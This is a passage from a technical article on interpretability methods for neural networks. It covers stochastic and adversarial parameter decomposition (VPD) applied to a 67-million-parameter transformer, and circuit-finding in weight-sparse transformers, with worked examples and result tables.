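1. Run the original network and use gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output.
2. Keep the pieces with the highest estimates, up to a number k fixed in advance.
3. Run the network with only those pieces as its weights, and adjust them so that the output matches the original.

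Two more losses push the pieces to add up to the original weights and push the matrices in each active piece towards low rank.

On the toy model of superposition, APD found pieces that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 7% to 11% too small. Braun and colleagues also tried it on their "compressed computation" model, in which 50 neurons handle 100 functions. APD learned a piece for each function. To test these pieces, the researchers removed half of them at a time. The error stayed fairly low when they kept the pieces for the active inputs and rose sharply when they removed those pieces. But some pieces also partly computed a second function, more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

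APD is impractical for larger networks. Every piece is as big as the network, so a thousand pieces take as much memory as a thousand copies of it. The results also depend heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. In addition, gradients are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a piece.

### Testing pieces by random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-size pieces with parameter subcomponents, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. A subcomponent is the product UVᵀ of two vectors, where V is the direction it reads and U is the direction it writes. For a 768 × 768 matrix, each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for circuits in superposition.

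Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also replaces k and the gradient estimates with small networks that predict each subcomponent's causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the original network depends on that subcomponent for a given input. SPD tests these predictions by shrinking each subcomponent by a random amount, up to the limit that the prediction implies is harmless. It trains the subcomponents and the small networks together so that the output stays the same despite the shrinking. A penalty keeps the importance values low.

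In toy models of superposition, the researchers could compare the pieces with the columns of W. The first number below is the average cosine similarity between a column and the piece that best matches it, and the second is the ratio of their lengths. Both equal 1 for a perfect match.

| Toy model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
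| 5 in 2, with an extra identity matrix | Failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra identity matrix | Failed | 1.000, 1.031 |

The identity matrix sits in the middle of the model and passes its input through unchanged. It tests for feature splitting, which a large transcoder could show even on a layer this simple. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the two-dimensional identity matrix but used only two, the fewest rank-one pieces that can add up to it. Splitting a needed subcomponent into two halves brings no advantage, because the network would need both halves and the total importance would double.

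The results on the compressed-computation model are harder to judge. For the matrix that feeds the neurons, SPD found 100 subcomponents, one per function, without APD's partial second functions. For the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back, SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together, which suggests that all the functions share a single mechanism. APD had divided the same matrix into 100 pieces, one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because k was badly chosen. They may be right, but they didn't know beforehand which answer to expect. SPD also split this matrix into roughly one piece per function when they set its importance penalty too high, although the larger output errors then indicated a problem.

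The model is also disputed. Bhagat and colleagues traced its apparent advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs, so its supposedly known mechanisms are less certain than the columns of W. SPD gave similar results when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, but these results varied with the random starting point. APD had struggled with more than two layers. The best evidence that parameter decomposition recovers true mechanisms therefore comes from the simplest models.

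### The adversarial version

Random removal worked on many toy models but showed several faults on language models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, responded with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, after the "v" in "adversarial"). It adds a search for the most damaging removals and a penalty on subcomponents that the network needs too often. They also fixed a fault in SPD that allowed masks to go below zero, which had caused much of its unwanted splitting. Each training step works as follows:

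1. **Split the weights.** Write each weight matrix as W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ, where c runs over the subcomponents. The remainder Δ contains whatever they miss, so the sum is always exact.
2. **Predict importance.** A separate transformer reads the original model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance g at each token. At g = 1 the subcomponent must stay whole, and at g = 0 the model should work without it. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
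3. **Choose masks.** Multiply each subcomponent by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 0.2, the mask can be anything from 0.2 to 1, and r = 0.5 gives 0.6.
4. **Run the masked model.** Replace the weights with W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ, using different masks at each token, and compare the output with the original.
5. **Update.** Adjust the subcomponents and the importance predictor to reduce the total loss.

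In SPD, each subcomponent's predictor received only a measure of how strongly the activations pointed along that subcomponent's V. This may not be enough, because later layers can cancel what the subcomponent writes or make no use of it. VPD's predictor receives input from every layer and every token, including later tokens, but it takes a lot of compute. Its stated dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the 67-million-parameter language model Bushnaq and colleagues used it on.

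The total loss, with the coefficients they used for that model, is:

L = 0.5 L_adv + 0.5 L_rand + 0.0002 L_imp + 0.0001 L_freq + 10⁷ L_Δ

The first two terms are both the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs. For L_rand the values of r are random, while for L_adv an optimiser chooses them to make the divergence as large as it can. L_Δ is the average squared entry of the remainders, which keeps them small. The other two terms, for a batch of N tokens, are:

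L_imp = (1/N) Σ_c s_c

L_freq = (1/N) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

Here s_c is the sum of gᵖ for subcomponent c over all tokens in the batch. When every importance is 0 or 1, s_c is the number of tokens on which the model needs that subcomponent.

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, an importance of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the sum, but at p = 0.4 it adds about 0.16. The lower exponent increases the relative penalty on small leftover values, so training tends to push them to zero.

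The masked model has the same layers and nonlinearities as the original and computes only with parts of the original weights, whereas a transcoder can learn a new function that imitates a layer. Removing a piece of the weights also avoids the choice between zero, mean and resampling ablation, because no activation needs a replacement value.

### Why the pieces must be removable in any combination

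VPD requires the output to stay the same no matter which of the unneeded subcomponents are removed, and no matter how much of each. A simpler but weaker test would only check the output with all of them removed at once.

Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so the simpler test could declare both unneeded. But removing either one by itself shifts the logit by 3. Under VPD's rule the model needs both, since each affects the computation even though the effects cancel. (Two routes that can each produce the answer cause the opposite difficulty, because the model can lose either one but not both.)

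Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a worthless decomposition that passes the simpler test perfectly. It has one piece for each training input, which gives the right output on that input and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One last piece, with an importance of 0 on every input, makes the total equal the original weights. Each input needs only one piece, but the decomposition is a lookup table that someone could build without examining how the network works.

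A network with a single weight shows what goes wrong. Suppose it computes y = 2x, and the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. The lookup table has three pieces, each equal to 2, plus a final piece of 2 − 6 = −4 that brings the total back to 2. On the input 3, keeping only that input's piece gives the correct output, 2 × 3 = 6. If the piece for the input 1 also stays in place, the weight becomes 4 and the output is 12. The decomposition fails VPD's test because the pieces for other inputs change the output. The correct decomposition has one piece, equal to 2, that the network needs on every input.

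The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains how a model closes brackets and another explains how it chooses pronouns, a model that keeps both sets should still do both tasks. Without the rule, each explanation might be valid only when the other set is absent.

Nobody can test every combination, and random samples can miss the damaging ones. Suppose a model has 100 unneeded subcomponents, of which 50 raise the correct token's logit by 0.1 and 50 lower it by 0.1. Their total effect is zero when all or none are present. Random masks typically shift the logit by about 0.3. An optimiser that keeps only the 50 that raise the logit shifts it by 5.

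The same example shows how the test can become too strict. When a network holds many circuits in superposition, each inactive circuit can add a little noise of this kind. The noise is harmless as long as it largely cancels, and a description that listed every inactive circuit as necessary would be useless. An unrestricted optimiser would force such a description, because it can always select the noise that points in one direction.

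Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict the optimiser so that it must find faults that affect many texts. When they evaluate a decomposition, the optimiser must use one set of r values for a whole batch. During training they use a scheme that needs less compute, in which each slot in the batch keeps its r values from one step to the next while the text in that slot changes. The optimiser updates these values three times per step.

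They justify this by how people would use a decomposition. Someone who deletes the subcomponents for biology might, by a small chance, pick a combination that disrupts the model on one unrelated text, whereas a systematic fault would disrupt it on many. How robust a decomposition must be is still an open question, but they suggest that it should at least survive the removals researchers plan to make. That standard is sensible for editing a model, but it leaves causal importance without a fixed meaning, because a subcomponent can count as unneeded in a short search for damaging combinations and as needed in a longer one.

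### When one piece serves several circuits

Even a decomposition that passes all these tests can contain polysemantic pieces. The sum of two rank-one matrices is sometimes also rank-one, in which case VPD can leave them combined unless its loss favors separating them.

Suppose circuit A copies the first input to neuron 1, and circuit B copies the second input to the same neuron. Their weight matrices, with rows separated by semicolons, are:

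A = [1 0; 0 0]

B = [0 1; 0 0]

A + B = [1 1; 0 0]

The sum reads along (1, 1) and writes along (1, 0), so it is also rank one. If the two circuits are never active together, the merged piece does the work of either. In a batch of 1,000 tokens where each circuit is active on 100, the penalties before applying their coefficients are:

| Decomposition | Tokens that need each piece | L_imp | L_freq |
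|---|---|---|---|
| One merged piece | 200 | 0.20 | 1.53 |
| Two separate pieces | 100 | 0.20 | 1.33 |

The importance penalty is the same either way, because exactly one piece is needed whenever a circuit is active. The frequency penalty is lower for two pieces, because the penalty on a piece more than doubles when the network needs it twice as often. The split also passes the removal test, because when only the second input is on, the input to A's piece is zero and removing that piece makes no difference.

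*Ping pong computation in superposition* provides a larger example, a construction that divides each layer into blocks of neurons and runs one circuit at a time. In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues consider, layers of width 21 hold 64 rank-one circuits. The circuits come in groups of eight that share exactly the same source neurons or the same target neurons, so each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. VPD could therefore describe all 64 circuits with eight pieces, one per group, and the importance penalty would not discourage this. Suppose a batch has 6,400 tokens and each circuit is active on 100 of them. The frequency penalty is then lower for 64 separate pieces (about 6.66) than for the eight merged ones (about 9.65).

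Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such merging. Some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along V and another when they pointed the opposite way. The frequency penalty can separate the two only if their inputs also differ in some other direction. If the inputs for one are the exact negatives of the inputs for the other, any piece that contributes to the first computation contributes the reverse to the second. Removing that piece from the second is then harmless only if something later in the network blocks its effect.

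They settled on the logarithm mainly by trial, but also give an argument from description length. An error in a subcomponent's stored numbers does harm only on tokens that need that subcomponent. If twice as many tokens need it, the same error does twice the total harm, so the numbers must be more precise. The number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of s_c. Counting those bits on every token that needs the subcomponent gives a total that grows like s_c log₂ s_c. They don't claim this is the best measure of simplicity, and no one has a general measure.

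The penalty can also favour splitting the weights too finely. In the one-weight network, it is 2 for the intended decomposition and 1 for the lookup table, and only the removal test rules out the lookup table. But the removal test might not catch every case. A subcomponent might detect plural nouns, with animals and tools reaching it along perpendicular directions. Two subcomponents, one for each kind of noun, could pass the removal test and have a lower penalty, although many people would call the original a single mechanism. The circle detector that Hamblin and colleagues pruned into separate parts raised the same problem. As with the earlier methods, the number of pieces depends partly on a setting, in this case the penalty's coefficient. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a low coefficient tends to produce fewer, more polysemantic subcomponents.

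### Grouping subcomponents into circuits

Each subcomponent lies in one weight matrix, while most circuits pass through several. VPD therefore has an optional last stage that groups subcomponents the model tends to need on the same tokens. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups to reduce this cost:

Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

Here k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens on which the model needs any part of group i, and r_i is the number of subcomponents in that group. The first term is the number of bits needed to name a group. The second penalizes large groups, because a researcher would have to examine the whole group whenever the model needs any part of it. α balances the two terms. For example, with 10,000 groups and α = 10, two equally common subcomponents merge if the model needs the second on more than about 60% of the tokens where it needs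 the first.

The removal test comes before the grouping, so it treats subcomponents as separate even when they later turn out to belong together. The optimiser can remove one half of a mechanism and keep the other, which makes the test stricter than it would be for whole groups. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes serious problems.

The method also groups subcomponents only if they are important at the same token. An attention head matches one token with another, so the subcomponents for the two sides of the match may never be important at the same token. The method would then leave them in separate groups even if they belong to one circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their analysis, because most subcomponents made sense individually. To find a circuit, they traced how the subcomponents influence one another on a particular prompt.

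## What parameter decomposition found in a small language model

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported using VPD to decompose a complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Each layer has six attention heads and 3,072 neurons, and the residual stream has 768 dimensions. They had trained the model on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters. It did not split the other parameters, which convert tokens into vectors and back.

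The decomposition allowed for up to 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 stayed alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. The model needs about 205 of these (2.1%) per token on average. The number alive varies between layers, from 3,709 in the first to 848 in the second.

### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with different sets of subcomponents and measured its loss on new text:

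| What runs | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss. With only the needed pieces, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training. Loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so a rise of just 0.01 corresponds to losing almost 18% of the compute. The only comparable figure the researchers found was 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The two models differ so much that this comparison is very rough.

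VPD could do much better on the test that keeps only the needed pieces if its training loss rewarded that directly. But a decomposition can pass such a test without describing how the network works, as in the lookup-table example, so the score under random shrinking is more informative.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. There is no obvious fair way to count active units, because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers while VPD uses two matrices per MLP. They therefore tried three counting methods, one of which compared the total number of active parameters. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for a given number of active units under all three methods.

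This comparison favours VPD, because VPD learns to match the model's final output while transcoders normally learn to match each layer's output. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final output as well. Some of these received inputs that already contained the errors of the transcoders below them, and others received clean inputs from the original model. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD:

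| | Tested with errors passed on | Tested with clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappears when the test matches the transcoders' training. But a transcoder that had learned what its MLP does should work with either kind of input, and these did not. They had apparently learned to correct one another's errors, which the original MLPs don't do. VPD was stable because its masked model uses parts of the original weights, and because training with random and adversarial masks had exposed it to many kinds of error.

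To measure how coherent the units are, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Subcomponents did about as well as features from standard transcoders, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Ignoring these raises the loss of the model under study only from 2.94 to 2.95. Features from transcoders trained on the final output did worse.

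### More capacity, but not more pieces

Larger transcoders tend to split features. To see whether VPD does the same, Bushnaq and colleagues ran it at half, one, two and four times the original capacity (about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents). The number of subcomponents that activated at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (The figure of 9,972 above uses a different threshold.) Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their extra capacity when they were enlarged from about 4,000 to 32,000 features. The VPD results are good evidence that the number of subcomponents it uses doesn't depend on how many are available.

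A second test compared the directions that units write to, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a close match. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in the large one. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one close match in the largest. This comparison overstates VPD's advantage, because subcomponents from different VPD runs often have no close match at all.

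The researchers found this when they repeated the decomposition from different random starting points. They matched each unit with the most similar one in another run and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Units compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.81 |
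| Cross-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final output | 0.35 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is low because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. It is still far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. But VPD finds about the same number of subcomponents each time, not the same ones. Better training might fix this, though Bushnaq and colleagues also think it quite possible that a network has many equally faithful decompositions. In that case, a subcomponent found in one valid decomposition might not appear in another.

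### Attention spread over several heads

Unlike a transcoder, VPD also covers the attention layers, splitting their matrices in the same way as the others. Each attention head multiplies the current token's vector by a query matrix and an earlier token's vector by a key matrix. How closely the two results match determines the attention score.

A query or key subcomponent has one read direction, which all six heads share, and a write direction with a separate part for each head. The score in any one head is therefore a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

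score = Σ_q Σ_k a_q a_k (U_qᵀ R U_k)

Here a_q measures how strongly the attending token's vector points along the read direction of query subcomponent q, and a_k does the same for the earlier token and key subcomponent k. U_q and U_k are the parts of the two subcomponents' write directions that belong to this head, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Suppose a_q is 2, a_k is 3, and the term in brackets is 0.5 for the previous token but −0.1 for a token ten places back. This pair of subcomponents then adds 3 to the previous token's score and subtracts 0.6 from the score of the token ten places back.

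The model's second layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so there are only 720 pairs to examine. Bushnaq and colleagues studied four of them in detail:

| Query subcomponent is active on | Key subcomponent is active on | Pair directs attention to |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every token | Nearly every token | The most recent tokens |
| Nearly every token (same subcomponent) | Punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words | Earlier boundaries in the text |
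| Forms of "to be" and similar verbs | "it" | An earlier "it" |
| Forms of "to be" and similar verbs (same subcomponent) | "there", "here" and "it" | An earlier "there", "here" or "it" |

The first pair produces the model's previous-token behaviour. One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers who work with whole heads would call it the previous-token head. But the pair also acts in most of the other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed its query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had strongly attended to them, while removing other query subcomponents made no visible difference. These results are much better evidence that the heads share a mechanism than the subcomponents' weight in several heads, because VPD's subcomponents span all the heads by default.

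The parts of the residual stream that the heads involved read from overlap about as much as chance would predict, or slightly less, so the heads probably carry different information forward rather than duplicating one another. The differences from chance are small, however, and Bushnaq and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

The second pair uses the same query subcomponent as the first, so removing that subcomponent would interfere with both behaviours. Only the key subcomponents distinguish the two behaviours, so the useful unit here is the query-key pair. The previous-token head also takes part in both, so separating it from its neighbours would not separate the behaviours.

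The last two pairs overlap in a different way. On a phrase such as "it is", both direct attention from the verb back to "it", mostly in the same head. The first does this more strongly and also works in cases where the second doesn't, such as "make it probable". Only the second handles "there is" and "here are". Their key subcomponents also tend to be important together with many of the same value subcomponents, which determine what information the heads move, so the two pairs probably pass on similar information. Neither pair is very precise. For example, the pair that targets "it" can link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

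These look like parallel circuits with partly redundant roles, but Bushnaq and colleagues left the circuits' effects on later layers to future work. It won't be clear whether the model needs both pairs to process "it is" until someone removes them separately and then together. The researchers suspect that VPD handled the second layer badly, partly because that layer's MLP subcomponents interact unusually often.

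### Two paths to "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed but calculated new importance values. These had to keep "her" likely under random and adversarial masks, but did not have to preserve the other predictions on the prompt. This left 150 subcomponents, and the researchers used gradients to estimate how strongly each directly influenced the others.

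The two largest contributions to "her" come from different paths. One carries the information that the princess is female. It starts at "princess", passes through the first layer's MLP and reaches "lost" through attention in the fourth layer. This attention step is general previous-token behaviour, unrelated to gender. Removing the path's last subcomponent from the original model changed the top prediction to "his".

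The other path starts at "lost" and passes through the MLPs of the first and third layers. It seems to detect a verb that a pronoun might follow. One of its subcomponents depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it responds strongly to the first "like" but weakly to the second. The two paths supply different parts of the answer, much like the size and last-digit paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

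A second prompt supports this reading. For "The prince lost his crown", 95 of the 150 subcomponents reappear at the same positions, including the path from the verb but not the one for femaleness. However, one subcomponent on the gender path isn't specific to gender. It responds to female names and text about women, but also to other contexts, many of them apparently scientific.

### Six pieces or 150

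When Bushnaq and colleagues searched without random or adversarial masks, they found a much smaller graph of six subcomponents, almost all from the same two paths. With only these six, the probability of "her" was 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the original model. The six also worked for "The lady lost her crown". But when an optimiser chose which of the other subcomponents to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six can produce the answer, but they leave out the subcomponents that normally suppress competing answers.

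Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that many published circuits probably have the same fault, because researchers usually look for circuits without an adversary. The difference between six and 150 exaggerates the problem, since the penalty on importance was about 11 times higher in the search that found six. In a second, fairer example, the model predicts the closing bracket ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. The penalties in the two searches differed only by a factor of two, but one search found 14 subcomponents and the other found 158.

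The researchers also checked this example against the original model. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015. Removing them from the larger graph lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but left it at about 1 when the importance values themselves were the masks. Using only this simpler test, the researchers would therefore have dismissed subcomponents that the original model clearly depends on.

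The larger graphs are also incomplete. Adversarial masks still reduced the probability of "her" to 0.443 in the 150-piece graph. A graph's size depends on how long the optimiser searches and how high the penalty is, so neither number measures how many pieces the circuit has.

The bracket example also shows how two contributions combine. One MLP subcomponent in the third layer and one in the fourth contribute most to ">". Removing them from the original model had these effects:

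| Removed | Probability of ">" | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.547 | |
| Fourth-layer subcomponent | 0.158 | 6.4 times |
| Third-layer subcomponent | 0.243 | 3.8 times |
| Both | 0.046 | 25 times |

The odds are the probability of ">" divided by the probability of everything else. The effect of removing both subcomponents is close to the product of their separate effects (6.4 × 3.8 is about 24). If either were a backup for the other, removing both would have a much larger effect. But they aren't independent circuits, because the third-layer subcomponent also feeds the neurons that drive the fourth-layer one. With both removed, the model's predictions shifted towards other delimiters such as ")", so it apparently still represented the need to close something.

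### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent has one function, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon but rarely to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these subcomponents with the direction that raises the score of "o", to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces.

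They compared this edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They trained the LoRAs to predict "o" after the same characters while changing the predictions on nearby tokens as little as possible. They then measured unwanted changes on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon and across the whole dataset. LoRAs trained on just 10 examples did better than the manual edit on nearby tokens but worse on the whole dataset. With 947 examples, they did better on both.

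Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents the edit as a demonstration that VPD finds real mechanisms in the model, though it acknowledges that fine-tuning still performs better. The edit does show that the subcomponent can pick out emoticons from their context. But the researchers overwrote its write direction, so the edit can't show that VPD had correctly identified what the subcomponent originally wrote. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have only a few subcomponents for them, so other behaviours may be harder to edit.

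The manual edit's main advantage may be that it needed no training examples. The researchers used VPD's importance values to select the examples for the LoRAs, so even these baselines relied on the decomposition.

### Whether the method is ready for larger models

In announcing VPD, its designers called parameter decomposition more or less ready for models that people care about. They have released their code and also decomposed a smaller two-layer model trained on simple stories, which gave cleaner graphs. Other researchers had applied the earlier SPD method to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but according to Bushnaq and colleagues, no earlier application had measured whether the pieces survive adversarial removal.

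VPD's pieces survive it only up to a point. The KL divergence from the original model's output rises steeply as the adversarial search gets longer:

| Steps of the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of about 8, so after 160 steps the masked model is much worse than random guessing. Since the optimiser had to use the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch, this points to faults in the decomposition by the designers' own standard. The designers don't want complete robustness, but they think VPD could be substantially more robust. They also aren't sure it is robust enough for explanations of separate behaviours to be combined into a larger one.

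The circuits are also incomplete as explanations. An attribution graph alone is not enough to compute the model's output, because it doesn't show how subcomponents interact inside neurons. In a preliminary measurement, most pairs interacted little, but a small set of subcomponents interacted with nearly all the others. The gradients used to build the graphs can also give wrong estimates. If an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change in the attention score has little effect, so the gradient underestimates the effect of removing the source.

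A more basic problem concerns circuits that are active at the same time. VPD tells pieces apart mainly by which tokens need them. Suppose circuit A copies the first input to the first output and circuit B copies the second input to the second output. Their sum is the matrix [1 0; 0 1], which can be split into rank-one pieces in more than one way:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

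Only the split in the first line separates the circuits. If every token uses both circuits, both splits need two pieces per token and have the same penalty. The first split has a lower penalty on tokens that use just one circuit, because they need only one of its pieces but both pieces of the second split.

One reader of the announcement raised a related worry, that the circuits most worth understanding may be useful on many tokens. One of the designers replied that VPD can find pieces needed on almost every token, such as the previous-token pair, but expected trouble if many circuits in the same layer were active on every token. The designer also didn't know whether VPD could yet separate two circuits under realistic conditions when both are active on a large share of tokens. In theory it should, because the correct split lowers the training loss, but the optimisation might not find it.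 This matters especially for parallel circuits, since they run on the same inputs.

Decomposing larger models would also take a lot of compute. Training VPD on this small model used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as training the model itself. Each training step ran the model several times, along with the much larger importance predictor. Applying VPD to a new model usually means retuning several settings, including the importance penalty and two learning rates. Goodfire plans to scale up the method but expects it will probably need further changes first.

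## Making the weights sparse so that circuits share less

The methods described so far try to separate circuits after training has mixed them. Another option is to train the model so that its circuits share less. If each neuron has only a few connections, few computations can pass through it.

A network can be made sparse without reducing its number of nonzero weights, by spreading them over more neurons. A dense layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights, and each receiving neuron has 1,000 inputs. If the layer has 10,000 neurons on each side and the same million nonzero weights, each receiving neuron has about 100 inputs, and 99% of the possible connections are zero. Since a network's capacity for independent circuits depends more on its number of weights than on its number of neurons, the wider network could in principle hold as many circuits with less overlap.

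### Training and pruning a sparse transformer

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained weight-sparse language models on Python code. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which introduces the work, describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

After every training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with a dense model and gradually keep fewer weights over the first half of training, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can return if one makes it large enough. They also keep about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

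To isolate circuits, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. A node is a neuron, a channel (dimension) inside an attention head, or a residual-stream channel that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, they trained an on-off mask over the nodes to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes low. They mean-ablated the nodes that were switched off, replacing each one's activation with its average over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which is a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

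Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. This measure probably favours sparse models, because the search for circuits removes nodes rather than edges, so every weight between two remaining nodes in a dense model counts toward the circuit's size, however little it matters. Still, deleting only the circuit from a sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not fully replace the circuit.

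### Closing a string

One circuit is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it chooses the closing quote in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote. A second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the last token. A positive signal favours a double quote, and a negative one a single quote.

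Suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 10 and 100 other tokens have a score of 0. The quote then receives e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 100), or about 99.5% of the attention, so the copied signal is almost entirely the quote type.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 could serve other computations that wouldn't show up on prompts about quotes, so Gao and colleagues also looked at the nodes' activations on ordinary code. One node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose it as a good example, though, and other nodes had less consistent meanings.

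### A duplicate route for counting brackets

Another task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is nested. The model detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200, so this explanation predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model makes this mistake, not just the pruned circuit.

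The published diagram of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out a parallel route. Two successive attention layers write the bracket average to the same residual channel. One head in the second layer essentially repeats the first layer's calculation, and another copies the first layer's result. When Gao and colleagues set the second layer's contribution to zero, the loss on ordinary code rose by 0.004 nats per token. When they replaced it with a linear function of the first layer's contribution, the loss rose by only 0.0007. This is good evidence that the two contributions are mostly redundant.

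The diagram shows the circuit with the second route removed and the first strengthened to compensate. According to the paper, this kind of rescaling can hide superposition. The example also shows that sparse weights don't prevent parallel circuits, and that a search for the smallest circuit tends to leave them out, because a duplicate adds nodes but little accuracy.

The complete computation is also more complicated than the diagram shows. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. In the harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other work, although less than in dense models.

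Mean ablation is a fairly lenient test too. In early experiments, resampling ablation was much harder for the circuits to pass.

### What single weights do on ordinary text

A task circuit shows what a weight does on that task, but not what else it does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked at single MLP weights across ordinary text. They removed one weight at a time, showed a language model the places in the text where the predictions changed most, and had it write a rule for when the weight matters.

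Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only on tokens where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. Restoring it only on the other tokens should then make little difference. A weight passes if the rule accounts for at least 75% of the effect and the other tokens for at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens and work reliably on new text.

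In the sparse code model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed the test. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, 0.4% passed. Sparse training produces a larger share of weights with one recognisable use, but most still fail the test. Some failures may be polysemantic weights, while others may have effects too small to measure. A rule describes only when a weight matters, so two circuits active in the same places could still share that weight.

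### Mapping Python constructs

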